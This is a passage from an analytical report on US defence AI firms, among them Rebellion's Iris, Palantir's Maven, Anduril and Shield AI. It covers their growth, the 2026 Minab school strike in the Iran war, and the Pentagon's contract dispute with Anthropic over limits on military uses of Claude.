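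The Pentagon can enforce its principles by writing them into contracts, testing the software and refusing to field anything that fails. For Iris, it could require a record of every flag and the crew's response. But the department also judges whether it has met its own standards, and outsiders cannot make it publish the results. The principles do not bind police forces or foreign governments, the customers that worried Rebellion's staff.

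Rebellion writes the code, so it can enforce the parts of its ethics page that concern design, for example by building in access limits and an off switch. It can only try to persuade its customers, though, and a company with few customers can't easily threaten to stop working with one.

A pledge not to sell to certain buyers would have been easier to keep, because the company could decline to sign a contract. Employees and journalists could also have checked it against known contracts, whereas "responsible use" is open to argument. A prime contractor might still have passed the software on, and later management could have dropped the pledge, as Google dropped its commitment on weapons. The pledge would also not have governed how an approved customer behaved, so the Navy would still have needed to test Iris properly. But it would have covered the gap that the other two sets of commitments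 leave, and it is hard to see why a company that spoke so often about democracy could not have named a few governments it would refuse.

Former staff alleged that colleagues had shared classified material in unsecured Slack channels and Google documents. Rebellion replied that it "strictly complies" with the rules. If the allegation were true, officials could have suspended the company's clearance, which they could not have done over a breach of its ethics page.

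### Rebellion Industries

The Navy extension should have run until about June 2026. By early December, neither the Navy nor Rebellion appeared to have published any results from the ship tests or confirmed that they took place. When Defense One asked in 2025, an official said only that the Navy was pursuing testing plans.

By then Rebellion Defense had become, or given way to, a company called Rebellion Industries. It uses the same web address and sells a product called Iris, but it names Shu Chowdhury as its founder and chief executive. It describes itself as "an old name given new meaning" and as a newly formed alliance that includes engineers who worked on Aegis. Remote First Jobs' *About Rebellion Industries*, a job-board profile and therefore a weak source, lists its founding year as 2025 and its size as 11 to 50 employees.

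There seems to be no public announcement of a sale, merger or name change, and no public explanation of why FitzGerald no longer runs the company. A new firm may have bought the name and the software, or new owners may have relaunched the old company. It is also unclear whether the Navy contract went with Iris, and whether the original investors recovered any of their money. If a ship's crew had made a mistake after relying on Iris, an investigator would first have to work out which company was responsible for the software.

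The new company mainly talks about protecting critical infrastructure, especially data centres, from drones. It offers a small radar called ARGUS and software called PRISM, which combines more than 40 sensor feeds into a single track for each object. Iris is now the screen where operators see the results. Chowdhury says on the website that ARGUS can see drones, hypersonic weapons and bad weather that current systems miss, but also that the company will "soon" solve the problem of perception, which suggests that the system is unfinished.

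In November 2026 Rebellion Industries agreed to buy short-range radars from Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company, under a pilot contract with deliveries until early 2027. According to Fox and Lion's *Hanwha Systems to export short-range AESA radar to U.S. firm Rebellion Industries* (2026), the two companies will combine the radar with Rebellion's software to detect drones, first at refineries, data centres, logistics centres and stadiums. Hanwha says its radar has a range of up to 10 kilometres and can distinguish drones from birds in fog and dust. The purchase may mean the ARGUS radar is not ready, or the two radars may do different jobs.

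Rebellion still says its systems "enhance human decision-making, not replace it". At a refinery or stadium, though, the person deciding may be a security guard, and the Pentagon's AI principles do not apply to private sites.

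## Palantir, Anduril, Shield AI and the argument by 2026

While Rebellion shrank, three other companies that had chosen military work grew much larger. Palantir sells software that combines data from many sources. Anduril makes sensors, drones, missiles and the software that connects them. Shield AI makes drones and the software that flies them. Peter Thiel co-founded Palantir, and his Founders Fund invested in Rebellion and backed Anduril from the start.

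### Four companies compared

The companies disclose different things, so their figures are only a rough guide to size. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract, the most the Pentagon may spend under it. *Shield AI took its drones from the 'Batcave' to the battlefield* (Mathews, 2025) gives the annual revenue that Anduril and Shield AI each stated.

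| Company | Main product | How close it comes to the use of force | Latest figures | Leaders on machines deciding to kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | Iris, which flags suspicious objects for a ship's crew | Advises on threats and weapons; a person orders the attack | About $5.5 million in public US military contracts in 2022 | The company's ethics page says humans should have "ultimate control" |
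| Palantir | Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform | Ranks weapons for a target and carries the user's order to strike | Maven contract ceiling above $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS | Alex Karp argues that rivals will not wait for Americans to settle the debate |
| Anduril | Lattice software, plus drones, interceptors and missiles | Makes the weapons as well as the software | Revenue of $1 billion in 2024, according to Mathews | Palmer Luckey rejects a blanket rule against it |
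| Shield AI | Hivemind pilot software and the V-BAT surveillance drone | Finds targets for others to hit; is also building a fighter jet | Revenue of about $300 million in 2025, according to Mathews | Brandon Tseng has said that nobody wants it |

Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI and a former Navy SEAL, told TechCrunch in 2024 that Congress did not want weapons in which an algorithm makes the final decision to kill. Luckey, Anduril's founder, took a different view in a talk that year, asking what was morally superior about a land mine that cannot tell a school bus from a Russian tank. His comparison shows that a weapon with good software could be better than a mine, but not that it would be better than a soldier who looks before firing. Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argued in a 2023 essay for The New York Times that adversaries would keep building military AI while Americans debated it.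 That is a reason to build the technology, but it does not settle what a machine should be allowed to decide.

### Maven under Palantir

Drew Cukor, who later ran Maven, helped bring Palantir's data software to American forces in Afghanistan in 2011, and they quickly came to like it. But by 2018 the company's Pentagon business seemed to be winding down. Maven "brought Palantir back to life", a member of the team told Manson, according to Kraus. Maven's first users saw its detections in the programs they already used to watch drone video. Cukor wanted one platform for everything and tried several developers, and Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System.

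The platform shows users a map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around each possible target. When the user selects a target, the software lists the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand.

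In 2018 Maven mainly helped with finding things, the first of the six steps in an American air strike. The platform now covers all six, though a person still makes the decisions. The Google employees were right to warn about how the programme would later be used, though it no longer used Google's models by then. General Chris Donahue, who used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, agreed with Manson that it was a weapons system and added that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

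In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting team of about 20 people used Maven to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without losing rigour or judgment. The exercises are better evidence of speed than of rigour or judgment, because a team can match another's output and still make more mistakes.

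In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, directed that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a continuing place in the budget. The Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system for 2027.

### Anduril and Shield AI

Anduril also worked on Maven. According to The Intercept's *Defense Tech Startup Founded by Trump's Most Prominent Silicon Valley Supporters*, the company began work in 2018 on a virtual-reality display that would let soldiers see the front line, identify possible targets and direct unmanned vehicles. Luckey and his co-founder Trae Stephens attacked Google in The Washington Post for giving up its Maven contract, but did not mention that Anduril was starting work on the programme.

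The display used Lattice, which builds a three-dimensional model of an area from sensors on the ground and on small helicopter drones. It labels what is in the area and sends the relevant parts to people in the field. Rebellion's Iris does something similar for ships. But Anduril went on to sell drones and weapons that Lattice can direct, so it can sell customers the sensor, the software and the missile together.

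The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software had stopped responding during a Navy exercise, and that a test of an Anduril interceptor had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that such setbacks are normal in weapons development. That is partly fair, since testing is supposed to expose faults, but a boat that stops in a busy shipping lane can endanger people who never agreed to take part in a test.

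Shield AI's Hivemind uses a drone's cameras, radar and other sensors to map its surroundings, then plans a route, avoids threats and carries out the mission without anyone steering it remotely. The first V-BAT surveillance drones the company sent to Ukraine did not have Hivemind, and Russian jamming defeated them. Engineers spent about eight months adding it. In summer 2024 the improved drone resisted seven jammers in one test, and in another it found a Russian air-defence system that Ukrainian forces then hit with a rocket. This is good evidence for the view that software improves fastest when soldiers use it, but it comes from a surveillance drone, whose mistakes a person can still catch before anyone fires.

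During a Navy test in 2024, Shield AI's V-BAT drone tipped over, and a serviceman trying to catch it grabbed the propeller, which cut off the tops of three fingers. The Navy grounded the drone for two weeks. Its investigators found that the company's briefing lacked sufficient emergency instructions and that its tip-over training had no practical exercises. Shield AI added a warning label and hands-on training, and later a way to launch and land without a person nearby. Ryan Tseng, then chief executive, denied that the company had deeper safety problems. He said the investigation had delayed many purchases, and Shield AI blames it for missing its $400 million revenue target for 2025 by $100 million.

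The accident cost the company money and led to a written inquiry that Mathews could obtain through a records request. A bad recommendation from targeting software is harder to trace. The Pentagon has exempted Maven from records requests for years.

### Why the three outgrew Rebellion

Nobody appears to have studied why these companies succeeded where Rebellion did not, so what follows is inference from four cases.

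Owning hardware probably helped Anduril and Shield AI. A customer can buy a V-BAT for about $1 million and use it, whereas Iris needs a ship, a combat system that another company built, and the Navy's permission to connect the two. Shield AI's accounts support this. Hivemind brought in only about 30% of the company's revenue in the year to March 2025. The part of the business most like Rebellion's, putting Hivemind on other manufacturers' aircraft, consisted of demonstrations that earned little.

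Palantir grew by selling software, so hardware cannot be the whole explanation. Palantir is the prime software integrator for Maven, and other suppliers' models feed into its platform. It deals with the Pentagon directly and can show officials how many people use its product. Rebellion often worked as a subcontractor on someone else's system, where it had less control over the data and less chance of winning the follow-on work.

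Starting earlier also helped these companies, but less than it might seem. Palantir was founded in 2003 and had been selling to the national security agencies for more than a decade before Rebellion existed. It also sued the Army in 2016 to win a contract, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Shield AI was founded in 2015 and Anduril in 2017, only two years before Rebellion. During those two years, Google was leaving Maven and the Pentagon needed willing suppliers. Money may have been as important, since Shield AI has raised $1.4 billion in equity, several times as much as Rebellion did. But investors also give more to companies that are already winning contracts.

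### The Iran war and the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before it. The total reached 13,000 within a month. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, Maven identified the most important targets and helped to choose the weapons.

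One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. By June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base.

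Journalists have pieced together several causes from officials and other unnamed sources:

- An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets, and the military's databases were not connected. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this from the Los Angeles Times.
- Officials ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". Three sources told CNN that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.
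- Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to a Bloomberg report that EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises.

These accounts are compatible. There could have been a warning that the information was old, while the note identifying the school was in another database. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon's inquiry had found that both outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. That could be true even if Maven did recommend the site, because software can process wrong information exactly as designed. But because Palantir sells a system for combining intelligence, it can reasonably expect questions about information the system failed to bring together.

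David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. If he is right, the children died even though the strike met the condition that the Pentagon and its suppliers have emphasised since 2018. Automation bias may have played a part, but the reports suggest that the volume of strikes mattered at least as much. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets long before, but old targets need checking again. If each check took half an hour, a thousand would take 500 hours, or 25 hours for every member of a 20-person team. Because the Army needs far fewer staff for this work, there are also fewer people who might notice a school among the targets.

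Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets, which makes meaningful human control harder. Larry Lewis, who has advised the government on reducing civilian harm, thought the bigger risk was that nobody checks the results afterwards. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up the same mistakes. He added that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. A defender of Maven can point out that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner without any AI. Better-connected software might also have caught the error at Minab.

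Only the Pentagon can settle much of this, and by 26 November it had still not released the findings of its investigation. The head of Central Command said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. In the week of 26 November, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven programme, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). The department had renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its officials' names from the website.

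The war also weakens the argument for speed. Supporters of Maven presented faster decisions as a decisive advantage, though they never promised that it would choose a good strategy. By July the commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the pace of strikes with progress towards victory.

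### From Google's refusal to the dispute with Anthropic

In February 2025, Google removed its promise not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments to support national security. Chris Lynch had made nearly the same argument when he was recruiting for Rebellion. Vanessa Moran, an employee who later resigned, told the Bulletin that Google's change left her "despondent".

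A year later, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, a company already deeply involved in military work, over the terms of that work. Anthropic's language model, Claude, had been running inside Maven on classified networks, where it helped analysts query data and find patterns. The company's contract barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with permission for "any lawful use".

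Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. Its position has some merit because, unlike a supplier, a government can be voted out. But requiring uses to be "lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 does not ban them.

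When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", which requires military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. On 27 February, the day before the war began, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. American forces reportedly still used it against Iran through Maven. Anthropic had negotiated limits on the military's use of Claude, but Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, it had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web.

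Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and CSIS described the results around June as mixed. The status of the case in December is less clear. The Pentagon had found other suppliers by then. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 at OpenAI signed a letter asking their leaders to refuse the same demands, but both companies agreed that spring to provide AI on classified networks. OpenAI says its technology will not be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that a government legal brief shows the Pentagon has also used Grok, the model from Musk's company, in Maven against Iran.

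The episode is a hard test of Lynch's claim that the people who build these systems decide how the military uses them. Anthropic had more leverage than Rebellion did, because the Pentagon depended on one model and could not replace it quickly, but Anthropic still could not make the Pentagon accept its limits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department would never again rely on a single model, so the next company to object will probably have less leverage.

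The Pentagon has adopted much of what Lynch and Eric Schmidt asked for. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth has made other transaction authority a preferred way to buy software, and said in November 2025 that he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon procurement, warned that badly written agreements of this kind can make it very hard to hold a contractor to account. These agreements also do not appear in the main public database of government contracts.

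On 30 September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A new command needs authority from Congress. Under a memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, officials are to discuss the necessary powers with Congress by the end of December and send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. The memo also sets a deadline for directing the armed services on careers in robotics. Despite the command's name, many of its drones may still have human operators. Directive 3000.09 would apply to the autonomous weapons among them. The memo's mission statement calls for cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and for "winning the cost exchange", but does not mention human control.
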